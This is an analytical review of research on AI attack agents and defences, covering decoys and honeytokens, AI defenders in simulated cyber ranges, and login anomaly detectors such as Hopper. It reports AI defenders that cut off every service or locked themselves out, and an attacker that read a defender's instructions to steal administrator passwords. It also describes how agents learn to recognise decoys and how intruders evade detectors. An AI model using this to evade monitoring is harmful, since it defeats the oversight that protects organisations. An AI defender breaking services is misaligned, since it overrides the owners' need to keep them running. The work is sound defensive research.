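The last column shows that the defence often redirected attacks to the copy rather than stopping them. The copy has the same flaw as the original, because the planner doesn't know where the flaw is and nobody has fixed it. An attack that would have worked on the real application also works on the copy, but it can't reach any real data there. The router typically confirmed ARTEX as an attacker after five or six requests, in under half a minute, and the copy then handled well over 90% of what ARTEX sent.

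The arrangement also lets the company act on what it has noticed without alerting the intruder, which is hard with Swire's hidden camera. The intruder, working on the copy, may think the attack has succeeded, while the company records a working attack on a flaw it didn't know about, which it can then fix.

Decoys were responsible for less of this than the paper's title suggests. In 28 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs, the router confirmed the attacker because the attacker sent a suspicious request to one of the places the planner had listed. Decoys and fake pages accounted for the other 23. So in slightly more than half of these runs, the owner's advantage came from reading the source code and knowing where to watch.

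On CVE-Bench, the planner's list also left out the part of the program with the real flaw in 17 of 39 plans. ARTEX still failed in all 17 cases, because it tried so many things that it set off another alarm first. In the most extreme case, it sent 31,409 requests to an upload page that didn't exist before it opened a decoy. A more capable attacker might go straight to the flaw. The researchers' reference attacks on their new tasks typically needed two or three requests for flaws of easy or medium difficulty. If the flaw isn't on the planner's list, an attacker that efficient could finish before the router confirmed the attack.

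Opus 4.8's five successes fit this worry. It was the only attacker to get through, even though the planner had an unfair advantage because its instructions included notes on how Opus 4.8 had attacked these same tasks. In four of the five cases Opus 4.8 broke into the real application, and in the fifth the application leaked its secret before the router had confirmed the attack. A version with extra rules and an AI model that added decoys during the attack reduced the successes from five to one, but with so few cases the difference could be chance. In two of the 31 valid CVE-Bench runs, several of ARTEX's attack attempts also reached the real application before confirmation, but they happened to fail.

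Roh and colleagues ran each task once per configuration, and AI agents vary a lot between runs. Of the tasks where ARTEX had succeeded without the defence, 30 had a valid run with it. ARTEX failed all 30, but that result is statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 11.6%. The missing CVE-Bench runs are less of a concern. Seven were invalid because ARTEX had used a web tool, and two applications failed to start properly. None of the invalid runs that the researchers recorded ended in a break-in to the real application.

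A bigger limitation is that the router never had to identify which requests came from the same source, because the attacker had its own entrance to the application. On the public internet, an attacker can change its address or use another stolen account, and the router would treat it as a new visitor with a clean record. Ten or a hundred agents could each send a few requests and share what they learned. Several employees can also share one address, so a router that identified people by address might send them all to the copy because of one intruder.

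A customer of the example company who was sent to the copy by mistake could update a delivery address, see a confirmation, and never receive the parcel. In 117 runs, the researchers' simulated harmless visitor was never sent to the copy, but it only followed links. It didn't log in, search or upload anything, which are the activities most likely to resemble an attack.

The study also has no comparison with a router that simply refuses to serve confirmed attackers. Ghifiardi's results suggest that refusing them might have protected the real application equally well, at least until they returned under another name.

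### Agents that expect decoys

Most of these agents had little or no help in recognising decoys, though Roh and colleagues told theirs to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) gave an attack agent a description of the signs that reveal common decoys. With the same models, tools and targets, its success in identifying decoys rose from 19% to 97%, and it mistook the one real service in the test for a decoy only 0.7% of the time. Without the description, the agents had mostly seen the same evidence but hadn't interpreted it as a sign of deception.

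The test favoured the attacker. The decoys were three free programs, researchers had already published the signs that give them away, and the prompt explained those signs. Nobody has published such signs for a fake refunds page that the example company wrote itself. But many organisations use ready-made decoys without changing them, and to spot those an attacker needs only to paste a page of text into the prompt.

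AgentSnare's developers ran Rouxii against their own system, with GPT-5.4 as the model. Rouxii broke into none of the 15 applications, compared with three when there was no defence. After first entering the fake computer, it still spent about half its actions there. It was harder to fool than an ordinary GPT-5.4 agent, with 77.6% of its claimed successes resting on fake evidence, compared with 96.5%. These results are encouraging for decoys that have no fixed giveaways, but they are weak evidence that such decoys protect the real application, because Rouxii broke into only three applications without the defence.

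Some decoys contain hidden instructions meant to confuse or redirect an AI model. These seem less durable, because developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions as a general safety measure (*Say Shibboleth*, 2026). The paper also cites work in which attack agents skip any machine they suspect is a decoy.

Some agents can recognise traps but fail to avoid them. Roh and colleagues found that ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs. In five of those 30, it called something else a decoy in the same report. In one run, it worked out that a leaked administrator password was fake because the login failed, then reported a fake key from the same file as real. Roh and colleagues compare this with a questionnaire study by Prinos, Brush and Denton, *Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026), in which AI models kept acting on traps that they said they had recognised.

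Other agents fall for decoys but recover. *AgentLSD* (2026) found that three models touched a decoy in 39% to 57% of the runs that contained one, with very different consequences.

| AI model | Tasks solved after avoiding the decoy | Tasks solved after touching it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 85% | 87% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 92% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 65% | 28% |

GPT-OSS typically spent about 14 steps on decoys, while the other models spent about four. Harder tasks may explain part of the gap, since an agent that is already struggling has more reason to follow a decoy. But knowing when to give up is a general skill that will probably improve as models do, which would make decoys that rely on wasting an attacker's time less effective.

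### What would still work against a trained attacker

None of these experiments trained a model to beat decoys. An attacker could do so in private by having a model practise on downloaded decoy programs. The trained model would probably recognise standard decoy products, ignore planted instructions and drop a false lead after a few steps.

An agent would have more trouble recognising a decoy without contacting it. Rouxii identified its decoys by connecting to them, sending logins or other requests, and studying the responses. In the Tularosa network, a single message to a decoy was enough to raise an alarm, so the company may already know an agent is there by the time it concludes that a machine is fake. Such an alarm means little on a public website, because strangers scan these sites constantly. But hardly anyone has a reason to contact a decoy inside the company's network, so one alarm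 there may be enough warning.

A honeytoken can be even harder to recognise. Suppose an intruder finds five database passwords in a settings file, all in the same format, and only one is real. Even a very intelligent intruder can't tell from the text which one that is, so the first password it tries has an 80% chance of setting off an alarm. But the company has to be careful where it puts the file, because an intruder that can watch the invoice page connect to the database can see which password the page uses and avoid the other four.

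An attacker who avoids anything that might be a trap passes up many of the easiest ways in, which gives the company some protection for its real mistakes. Real networks are full of forgotten test servers and passwords left in plain text, which attackers usually exploit but which can look like decoys. The Tularosa tester who spotted decoys also reported that every machine seemed as if it could be one.

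The company's own AI agents may cause more trouble than the attacker's. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate AI agent had the correct key in its instructions but found a fake one on the debug page, used that instead, and lost its access. The system restored access after 15 minutes, which is a sensible precaution for a company whose staff use agents to fetch things. An alarm from a decoy will still usually deserve attention, but someone may have to check whether an employee's agent set it off.

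## Contests between AI attackers and AI defenders in simulated networks

In most of the decoy experiments, the defenses protected a single web application, often by following rules the researchers had set in advance. A cyber range lets researchers test a defender that explores a whole simulated network and decides for itself what to do. They can restore the range to its starting state after every attack, and they score each attacker by how far it gets, usually by counting the machines it takes over or the planted files it reads. If nobody defends the range, the score measures the attacker's skill against a network that never reacts.

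### Ranges with nobody watching

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. KBY Technologies reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success was $168.

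Zero Energy has no security team, so a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI notes that the results can't show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access on a live network. The range is also smaller than most company networks and has no real users. A mistake in its set-up gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended.

The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) the same day. It now considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date, but thinks attacks like these would probably be detectable. However, a basic alerting system flagged nothing when AISI had AI agents attack a copy of its own cloud platform.

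The low price helps owners too. For about $2,000, the example company could run a dozen such attacks on a copy of its own network and close any routes the attacks revealed.

### Three places to put a defender

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) added AI defenders to several cyber ranges. The attacker in every defended run was Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model that newer models have since overtaken. It was given little more than a starting address and had to discover the rest of the network.

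The first tests with defenders used two networks from MHBench, a free cyber range platform, and each session lasted an hour. The smaller network had two web servers and four databases. The larger had ten web servers, ten employees' machines and ten databases. All the web servers on a network shared the same well-known flaw, and after exploiting it the attacker could reach other machines using stored keys and a default password. The defenders had administrator rights on the machines they guarded, but nobody told them which attack to expect.

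| Defender, also running Claude Opus 4.6 | Targets captured, 6 machines | Targets captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18, 20 or 21 of 30, depending on the machine |
| A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The paper's introduction describes a fall in attacker success from 100% to 0% on both networks, but even when the larger network was undefended, the attacker captured only two thirds of its targets because it never found the way to the ten databases. The paper's "defender success" figures count those ten as saved, so a defender that changes nothing scores 33%.

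An attack graph would have predicted that the single agents would fail. One agent protected a web server, but nine other web servers had the same flaw. Another protected a database that the attacker never came close to reaching.

The defenders in the last two rows differ in what they know. The separate agents each saw one machine and didn't coordinate, while the central agent could see the whole network. Both arrangements stopped every capture, so control of every machine was enough here, and the test was too easy to show whether seeing the whole network helps. The central agent cost far less on the larger network, at $1.31 compared with $63 for thirty separate agents.

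The winning defenders' main tactic was to set the machines' firewalls to reject traffic by default. They finished within about 15 minutes, whereas the attacker had needed more than 20 minutes to capture anything when there was no defender. On the larger network, these firewall settings made every server unreachable. The researchers had told the defenders to keep services running but didn't score whether they did, so a defender that disconnected all thirty machines would have scored equally well.

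### Keeping the service running

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had already measured this problem in 2025, in 23 contests between two AI teams. Each team received an identical vulnerable machine and had 15 minutes to defend it while attacking the other team's. All agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agents had full control of their own machine, while the attacking agents had only the address of the machine they were attacking.

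| Result | Machines, out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Attacker got in | 13 (28%) |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 25 (54%) |
| Defender fixed a flaw and kept the service fully available | 11 (24%) |
| Defender did both and nobody got in | 7 (15%) |

Defenders look clearly better than attackers if fixing one flaw counts as success. If they must also keep the service running, their success rate is 24%, which is not statistically significantly different from the attackers' 28%. People who cite the study as evidence of parity usually mean this second result. But with so few contests, it is compatible with anything from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers.

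The rates also measure different things. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines, but only seven of these count as successful defenses under the strictest measure. On the other 26, the defender had fixed nothing or the service had gone down. An owner might still be happy with some of those 26 results.

In the match records, attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines where the defender had fixed a flaw (32%) and 5 of the 21 where it hadn't (24%). These figures give no evidence that the fixes kept many intruders out. Some fixes may have come too late or addressed the wrong flaw, and flaws that are easy to find help attackers as well as defenders.

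Defenders lost availability on 14 of the 25 machines they fixed, often because they had changed unrelated settings such as remote login. They could change the system but didn't know what each part was for. The example company knows that only its three application servers and its backup machine need to reach the database, so it can reject every other connection without stopping anyone's work. This kind of knowledge would make the blunt defence from the MHBench tests practical for a business.

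Without it, companies have good reason to restrict their automated defences tightly. Attackers have less reason to restrict their agents, since they face far fewer consequences if one crashes somebody else's server. Martin reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep pace.

### Two harder networks

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* also tested defenders on two commercial training ranges built for military, government and business customers. The defender had almost every home advantage: a map of the network, administrator passwords, access to the monitoring tools and a 30-minute head start. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.6 as the defender, and also alias2-mini, a small specialist model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

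| Network | Defender | Machines taken over | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min |
| Technology company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min |
| Health provider and government agency | None | 16, including some beyond the original 15 | about 48 h in several sessions |
| Health provider and government agency | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 6 h 53 min |
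| Health provider and government agency | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 | 4 h 39 min |

On the undefended technology company's network, the attacker found a password in a settings file, reused it elsewhere, and signed in to two monitoring tools that still had their factory passwords. It used no software flaws, and the owner could have looked up and changed every password it used.

While defending that network, Claude Opus 4.6 changed all the passwords in the main account system. It also blocked the attacker's address after detecting thousands of login attempts. But it left the factory passwords on the two monitoring tools. The attacker signed in to one, searched the company's telemetry, and found the commands the defender had used to change passwords. These included a new administrator password, which the attacker used to take over the account system.

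This defender had access to both tools, so it was well placed to notice their passwords. It also made the company's telemetry useful to the intruder. One-way monitoring, the lesson Nicholas Weaver drew from Rob Joyce's talk, guards against this.

The small model did worse, although it raised an alarm sooner, after about 20 minutes instead of two hours. The paper calls this ten times faster, but it is about six times faster. The alarm may not have been about the attacker, because one of the paper's tables describes the traffic that alias2-mini blocked as connections from the network's own monitoring software.

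The defending model did very little with the early alarm. It started 66 agents, most of them on tasks unrelated to the attack, and changed no passwords in the main account system. Within 1 hour 44 minutes the attacker had copied the stored password data for every account in that system. At hour four the defender turned off password logins on its own machine before setting up another way to log in, and locked itself out for the rest of the exercise.

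Claude Opus 4.6 looks much more impressive on the other network. It removed malware left over from an earlier intrusion, tightened both organisations' firewalls, detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying and failing to get back in.

The alias2-mini run makes it hard to say how much of this the defender achieved. That model put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the firewalls. It also watched the internal network while the attack was on the public-facing one, and never detected the attacker. The attacker still made no progress, because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts. The attacker might also have failed against Claude Opus 4.6 even if that defender had done nothing.

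The undefended comparison is inconclusive because the attacker had about 48 hours for it. In its first undefended session, which lasted 4 hours 10 minutes, the attacker captured only three machines. Compared with that session, a good defence saved three machines in about the same time, a much smaller achievement than saving all of them.

### Did skill beat knowledge?

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that when a defence requires judgment, a less capable defender can't make up the difference just by knowing a network that the attacker doesn't. They base this mainly on alias2-mini's failure at the technology company.

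That failure shows that a defender can have nearly all the relevant information and use almost none of it. Both defenders received the same map, passwords and tools, so comparing them measures skill rather than how much the information helped. To measure that benefit, the researchers would have had to withhold the information from one defender.

The run with Claude Opus 4.6 on both sides is more troubling for defenders. The defender had the map, the head start and a model as capable as the attacker's, yet it lost control of the account system. If knowing its own systems helps a company a lot, one would expect the defender to win under these conditions. But it lost through one specific oversight, and another run might have gone differently.

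Each defender had only one run on each commercial network, four in all, and the paper does not give the number of runs for the MHBench results. The number of runs matters because AI agents vary so much. In one of the two undefended sessions at the technology company, the attacker took over six machines, partly because some workstations crashed. It also took over six in the session defended by Claude Opus 4.6, so the fall from eleven machines to six could easily be luck. The extra eight hours the attacker needed are better evidence that this defender helped, though they also come from a single run.

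The attacker was also easier to detect than a careful intruder would be. The researchers had told it to be stealthy, but it kept scanning the network and guessing passwords. They acknowledge that their results probably overstate how well defenders detect attacks.

The researchers have a commercial interest, although the paper declares no competing interests. Several work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, and others work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the commercial ranges. They argue that small models running on a customer's own computers can be competent defenders, and they attribute alias2-mini's failures to instructions written for a different model. Better instructions might well have helped. But the favourable evidence comes mostly from MHBench tests that a defender could win by blocking all traffic, and from a network that resisted the attacker without the model's help.

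A company that gives an AI defender everything it knows also creates a single place from which an intruder can steal that knowledge. In an early run of these experiments, the attacker and the defender shared a management machine. The attacker read the defender's instructions, found administrator passwords in them, and bypassed the defences completely. The researchers then moved the two agents to separate machines.

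### What a better-informed defender gains

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* never varied only the defender's knowledge. *ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) came closer to doing so. It tested four AI attack systems against three levels of defender, with 100 runs for each combination. Claude Opus 4.7 powered all the attackers, the defender and a judge.

The attacker starts on a Windows server and tries to reach a goal, such as stealing passwords or moving to a second server. After each round, the defender reads the server's logs and decides whether they show an intrusion. The judge scores the defender's evidence out of 100. If the score is 75 or more, the attacker's progress in that round doesn't count, and the judge forbids the attacker from repeating the actions that revealed the intrusion.

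The weakest defender gets logs full of ordinary activity and no detection rules. The middle one gets four detection rules and logs without the ordinary activity. The strongest also gets a description of the attacker's usual techniques and a history of earlier detections.

| Attacker | Weakest defender | Middle defender | Strongest defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZERO-APT, built by the researchers | 94% | 77% | 52% |
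| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 94% | 63% | 37% |
| PentestGPT, whose commands a person carries out | 70% | 41% | 12% |
| Aurora, which plans the whole attack in advance | 84% | 20% | 0% |

Comparing the middle and strongest defenders gives the cleanest test of knowledge in any of these studies, because both use the same model, rules and logs. The extra information lowered every attacker's success rate by 20 to 29 percentage points, more than the 15-point gap between ZERO-APT and Claude Code against the strongest defender. Better-informed defence also outweighed a large difference in attacker ability, since PentestGPT beat the weakest defender more often than the much stronger ZERO-APT beat the strongest.

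However, this was knowledge of the attacker's usual techniques, which a company doesn't get by owning the network. The step from the weakest to the middle defender is closer to the advantage of knowing one's own network, since a company with a perfect baseline of normal activity could in effect subtract that activity from its logs. But no real company has a perfect baseline. The middle defender also gained four rules, so it is impossible to tell which change helped more.

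Aurora did well against the weakest defender in four of the five scenarios but failed 16 times out of 20 in the fifth, where the researchers had blocked the obvious route beforehand. It never succeeded against the strongest defender. A defender's knowledge seems to help most against an attacker that can't change its plan, as Peter Swire's interviews about scripted attacks also suggested.

The attackers' results, too, reflect more than skill, because the attackers received different feedback when they were caught. The judge told ZERO-APT what had given it away, while Claude Code was told only that it had failed, and Aurora received no feedback. Real intruders seldom get an explanation, so ZERO-APT's lead over Claude Code would probably be smaller in real attacks. Zheng and Zhu also designed the scenarios themselves, used only two servers, and did not let the defender change anything on them.

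### An experiment that would separate the two

In each of these studies, something else changed along with knowledge or skill.

| Comparison | Intended difference | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Defender placements on MHBench | How much of the network the defender sees | How many machines it can change |
| Two defenders on the commercial ranges | Defender's skill | How well the instructions suit the model |
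| ZERO-APT's weakest and middle defenders | Defender's knowledge | Noise in the logs, and detection rules |
| ZERO-APT's attack systems | Attacker's skill | What the attacker learns when caught |
| Attackers and defenders in the 2025 contests | Role | Knowledge, control and what counts as success |

A better experiment could use a copy of the example company's network, with simulated staff and customers. Two defenders would run on the same model, with the same instructions, head start and control over every machine. One would have to learn about the network by exploring it. The other would also receive an accurate attack graph, a year of login records and a list of the connections the business needs. Each would face a weaker and a stronger attacker that started with the same information. A defender would lose if the attacker copied the customer records or if the invoice page went down for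 more than a few minutes.

Suppose the defender lost this often (the numbers are invented):

| | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Defender has to explore | 40% | 70% |
| Defender starts with the company's knowledge | 15% | 40% |

Here an informed defender does as well against the stronger attacker as an uninformed one does against the weaker, so the company's knowledge exactly offsets the attacker's extra skill. If the bottom-right figure were 65%, the knowledge would have helped against the weaker attacker but hardly at all against the stronger. Researchers who tested only one attacker could not tell these cases apart.

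Researchers would need about 93 runs in each of the four cells, or 372 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 30% and a 50% loss rate. The attacks would cost about $62,000 at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes on Zero Energy. The defenders would cost extra, and the researchers would have to repeat the experiment on several networks, since one unusual network could decide the result. But Zheng and Zhu have already carried out 1,400 runs, so the scale is reasonable.

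The researchers should also record why the defender lost each time. A defender that lacked a crucial fact needs better records, while one that had the fact but ignored it, as Claude Opus 4.6 apparently did with the monitoring passwords, needs better judgment or a checklist.

A third defender with a two-year-old map would also be worth adding, since many real companies have something like that. This defender might do worse than one with no map, because it would have less reason to look for a server that the map leaves out.

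## Tests of detection against a baseline of normal behaviour

A simulated network has almost no history, whereas the example company has a year of login records. If knowing their own systems helps defenders much anywhere, it should help here, because only the company can tell that something has never happened on its network before.

### How a detector scores a login

The company could build a simple baseline from the last 30 days of logins. A program counts the days on which each combination of account, starting machine and destination occurred. The payroll clerk's account might have logged in from the clerk's laptop to the file server on 21 of those days, and to the backup machine on none. The program can keep similar counts for the hour of each login or the amount of data copied.

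To score a new login, the program works out how unusual each feature is and combines the results. Suppose only one login in 200 takes a route this rare, and only one in 50 happens at an hour this odd. If the two features were unrelated, one login in 10,000 would be at least this odd in both respects, or 100 a day on a system with a million logins a day. The true number is probably higher, because an engineer called out at three in the morning often signs in to an unfamiliar server.

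The idea goes back at least to a 1980 report by James P. Anderson, which Axelsson (1999) cites in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Anderson reasoned that somebody using a stolen account adds activity to it, which might show up as odd hours or unusual amounts of data. Axelsson distinguishes this approach, anomaly detection, from policy detection, in which the owner decides in advance what nobody should do. The company could make a rule that no laptop may connect to the database. Such a rule needs no record of past activity, but somebody has to know what the database is for.

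### A thousand false alerts a day

Suppose ten of the company's million daily sessions are hostile, and a detector catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises about ten true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so each alert has only about a 1% chance of being real. Most people expect a much higher chance from a detector that sounds so accurate because they forget how rare intrusions are, a mistake statisticians call the base-rate fallacy.

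| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

For an alert to be as likely real as false, the false positive rate must be about one in 100,000. Axelsson reached the same figure for a small office with a million records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. At that rate, two thirds of a perfect detector's alerts would be real, compared with 58% for a detector that caught only 70% of hostile records. Cutting false positives therefore makes alerts much more reliable than catching more intrusions does. Axelsson doubted that any detector could achieve such a low false positive rate while still catching at least half of the hostile activity.

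The arithmetic is correct, but it treats every session separately. If all ten hostile sessions belong to one intruder, the company needs to catch only one of them. A stricter detector that caught each session half the time would miss all ten in only one of 1,024 intrusions, provided that its chance of catching each session was independent of the others. The company can therefore accept a much lower detection rate per session in exchange for fewer false alerts.

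It can also require two kinds of evidence. Suppose a session raises an alert only if it fails two unrelated tests, each as accurate as the detector above. False alerts fall from 1,000 a day to one, while true alerts fall only from 9.9 to 9.8. Real tests are never completely unrelated, as the example of the engineer at three in the morning shows. A second test helps most when it checks a different kind of evidence from the first.

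### Why real networks are harder than tests

Detectors often perform better in tests than in use. Axelsson was sceptical of a 1998 evaluation that reported low false alarm rates, because the developers had trained their systems on data very similar to the test data. Ordinary activity on a real network is much more varied and keeps changing after the developers have finished.

In *Hopper*, Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) studied login records from Dropbox, the file-storage company. They found that alerting on every new combination of account and machines would have produced over 1,600 alerts a month, even after they had removed most of the routine logins. The new combinations arose when people took their turn on call, came back from a long holiday, or used a service that their job rarely required.

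The detector correctly flagged these logins as unusual, but being unusual doesn't show whether an event is hostile. To find that out, somebody has to look up the on-call rota or ring the employee. The company has this information, but usually not in the same place as the login records.

Developers also have few real attacks to learn from. Dropbox knew of no intruder who had ever moved between its internal machines. A developer in that position can train a detector on plenty of normal behaviour but has to invent most of the attacks used to test it.

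### Hopper

Ho and colleagues built Hopper to find lateral movement in Dropbox's records without alerting on every rare event. Their data covered 15 months, from January 2019 to April 2020, and included 784 million successful logins between 2,327 machines.

The researchers first discarded more than 99% of the logins. Many were by-products of the way Windows records printing and password checks, and gave nobody any real access. Another 16 million came from about 30 automatic connections, such as servers copying files to each other, which Hopper ignored after the security team had reviewed them. This left about 3.5 million logins, with roughly 4,000 on a typical day.

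Hopper then joins logins into chains. Its graph records logins that have happened, unlike an attack graph, which shows where an intruder could go. In the example company, one chain might start on the payroll clerk's laptop, continue to the file server under the clerk's account, and end at the database under the backup account. Hopper looks for chains that switch accounts and reach a machine that the person who started the chain hasn't used before. Intruders usually need to do both, because the first account they steal rarely has access to what they want. Honest employees often use a machine for the first time, but they seldom reach it through somebody else's account.

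The logs don't show who is behind each login, so Hopper infers this by linking the login to any that reached the machine it came from in the previous 24 hours, Dropbox's limit on session length. If only the clerk had signed in to the file server in that time, the change of account is clear, and Hopper raises an alert if the login is to a machine that is new to the clerk. If the backup administrator had signed in too, either of them might have opened the database. Hopper scores the chain for rarity only in these unclear cases, and the researchers set it to raise about five alerts a day from them.

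They tested it on 326 simulated attacks and one attack by Dropbox's red team, employees who attack their own company to test its defences. They also ran SAL, an earlier detector, on the same cleaned data. It looks for rare logins that don't fit general patterns, such as engineers in New York signing in to machines in San Francisco.

| Detector | Attacks detected | False alerts in 13 months | False alerts a day |
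|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 309 of 327 (94.5%) | 3,560 | 9 |
| SAL, set to raise as few false alerts as Hopper | 156 of 327 (47.7%) | 3,556 | 9 |
| SAL, set to detect as many attacks as Hopper | 309 of 327 (94.5%) | 27,927 | 71 |

Both detectors had the same data and a baseline, so the eightfold difference comes from Hopper's checks on who started a chain of logins and whether the account changed.

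Hopper's false positive rate was 0.12% of the cleaned logins, almost the same as in the example that produced 1,000 false alerts a day. Hopper produced only nine a day because so few logins were left to check. Across all 714 million logins in the test period, it raised one false alert per 200,000 logins, which is better than Axelsson thought likely. Much of that success came from Dropbox knowing which logins it could ignore. Hopper can't detect an intruder who uses an ignored connection, although the accounts on those connections had few permissions.

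Nine alerts a day are few enough for a security team to check. Over the 13 months, however, 3,560 alerts were false, and the only true one outside the simulations was for the red team. Axelsson expected people to start ignoring alarms that are usually wrong, even when there are few enough to investigate. The test couldn't show whether Dropbox's analysts would still have checked nine alerts a day carefully in the thirteenth month.

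The simulated attacks also suited Hopper, because the researchers assumed that an intruder needs another account. In a company where most employees can open the database, an intruder could reach it without changing accounts. Ho and colleagues say that such a company would gain more from tightening its permissions than from any detector.

Better use of what Dropbox already knew would have removed many of the errors. Hopper missed 18 attacks, nine of them because the login data listed the wrong owner for a machine or mixed up laptops and servers. Hopper would have caught all nine with the correct details, which were in more up-to-date records elsewhere in the company. Of the 2,216 false alerts about clear changes of account, 41.5% came from administrators setting up laptops at a remote office that the company knew about but the researchers' filters had missed.

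### Intruders who look normal

An intruder with a stolen password can work entirely with the remote-access programs that the company's administrators use, which security professionals call living off the land. The intruder then leaves no malicious software to find, and each session may look like the account owner's ordinary work. In that case, the earlier calculation, which gave a detector ten separate chances to detect an intruder, no longer applies, because a detector that accepts the first session will probably accept the other nine for the same reason.

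In 82 of the attacks that Ho and colleagues simulated, the intruder used only routes that honest employees had already taken, and Hopper still caught 75. Even if an intruder copies each login in a chain, the whole chain may make no sense for the person who started it. Hopper missed nine stealthy attacks, all on routes used on at least three earlier days. It would have caught those too if its limit on alerts about unclear chains had been 11 a day instead of five.

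Imitation also requires a suitable route. For 37 of 50 randomly chosen employees, an intruder had no way to reach a high-value server through familiar logins alone. The simulated intruder could choose from the full login history, which a newcomer wouldn't normally have but can sometimes get, like the AI attacker in the previous section that searched the defender's telemetry.

Hopper links logins only if they fall within 24 hours of each other, so a patient intruder can also wait on a shared server until somebody else signs in, then make the next move look like that person's. But waiting gives the company more time to find the intruder by other means.

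An intruder may also have been in the network before the company started measuring. If somebody has used the backup account to read the database every week since spring, a baseline built in autumn will include those visits as normal. Collecting more telemetry doesn't help, because the new records also contain the intruder's visits. A baseline that starts clean can also come to include an intruder later. A detector that alerts on first visits warns the company only once, and if nobody checks that alert, later visits won't trigger another.

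Policy rules don't have this weakness. The example company knows from the design of its backup system that no person should ever sign in with the backup account, so it can forbid such sign-ins no matter how often they have happened. Writing the rule may even uncover the intruder, since the company would have to find out who has been breaking it.

Legitimate changes can cause false alarms. On the day the company replaces its backup software, every backup login is new. A 30-day baseline will also flag a job that runs once a quarter. A one-year baseline would include that job, but it would also treat a former administrator's old habits as normal long after they moved to sales. The company knows about the new software and the administrator's move, and could update the baseline the same day if the people making these changes told the people running the detector. Hopper deals with new staff by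 ignoring single logins from accounts and machines less than a week old. This avoids many pointless alerts, but Hopper can miss an attack that uses such a login.

### AI models that investigate alerts

Axelsson assumed that alerts go to one security officer, who probably has other duties and can deal with only a few. An AI model could read a thousand a day, probably at modest cost. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models the logs of a fictional company that had suffered a defaced website and a ransomware attack, and asked 31 questions about what had happened. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about 31 cents per attempt at a question. If checking an alert takes about as much work, a thousand a day would cost around $310 a day.

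The logs and questions come from a public competition run by Splunk, which sells software for searching logs. Because the models might have seen the answers in training, the researchers also asked them the questions without giving them access to the logs.

| AI model | Points scored with the logs | Points scored from the questions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 18.4% |
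| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 54.9% |

Opus 4.8's top score is hard to interpret because the model got half the points without looking at any evidence. The results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra are more convincing because those models could answer little without the logs. The exact ranking is less meaningful, since each of the three GPT-5.6 models scored 12 to 14 points lower when the researchers ran them again later in July, for reasons the researchers couldn't isolate.

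Kassianik and colleagues also argue that extra spending helps attackers more than investigators, but this held for only two of the four models they compared on this point. Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 percentage points on a set of hacking challenges when it could spend more than 80 cents on each, but only 2.6 points on the investigation. GPT-5.5 showed the reverse, gaining 2.6 points on hacking and 6.9 on the investigation, partly because it had already solved most of the hacking challenges cheaply.

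A question is a large hint because it implies that there is something to find, and for 23 of the 31 questions the model also received the answers to earlier ones. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026), models did not have this help. They had to search 75,000 to 135,000 raw Windows log records and mark the hostile events without being told what kind of attack had taken place. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, marked 3.8% of the hostile events on average.

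Simbian, the company behind this test, sells AI agents for security teams, so it benefits if customers conclude that a general model isn't enough. The 3.8% figure may also understate how well the models would do in practice, since a company can detect an intruder without finding every hostile event. Opus 4.6 found at least half of the events for five of the 13 types of attacker activity. None of the other four models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, found half of the events for any type.

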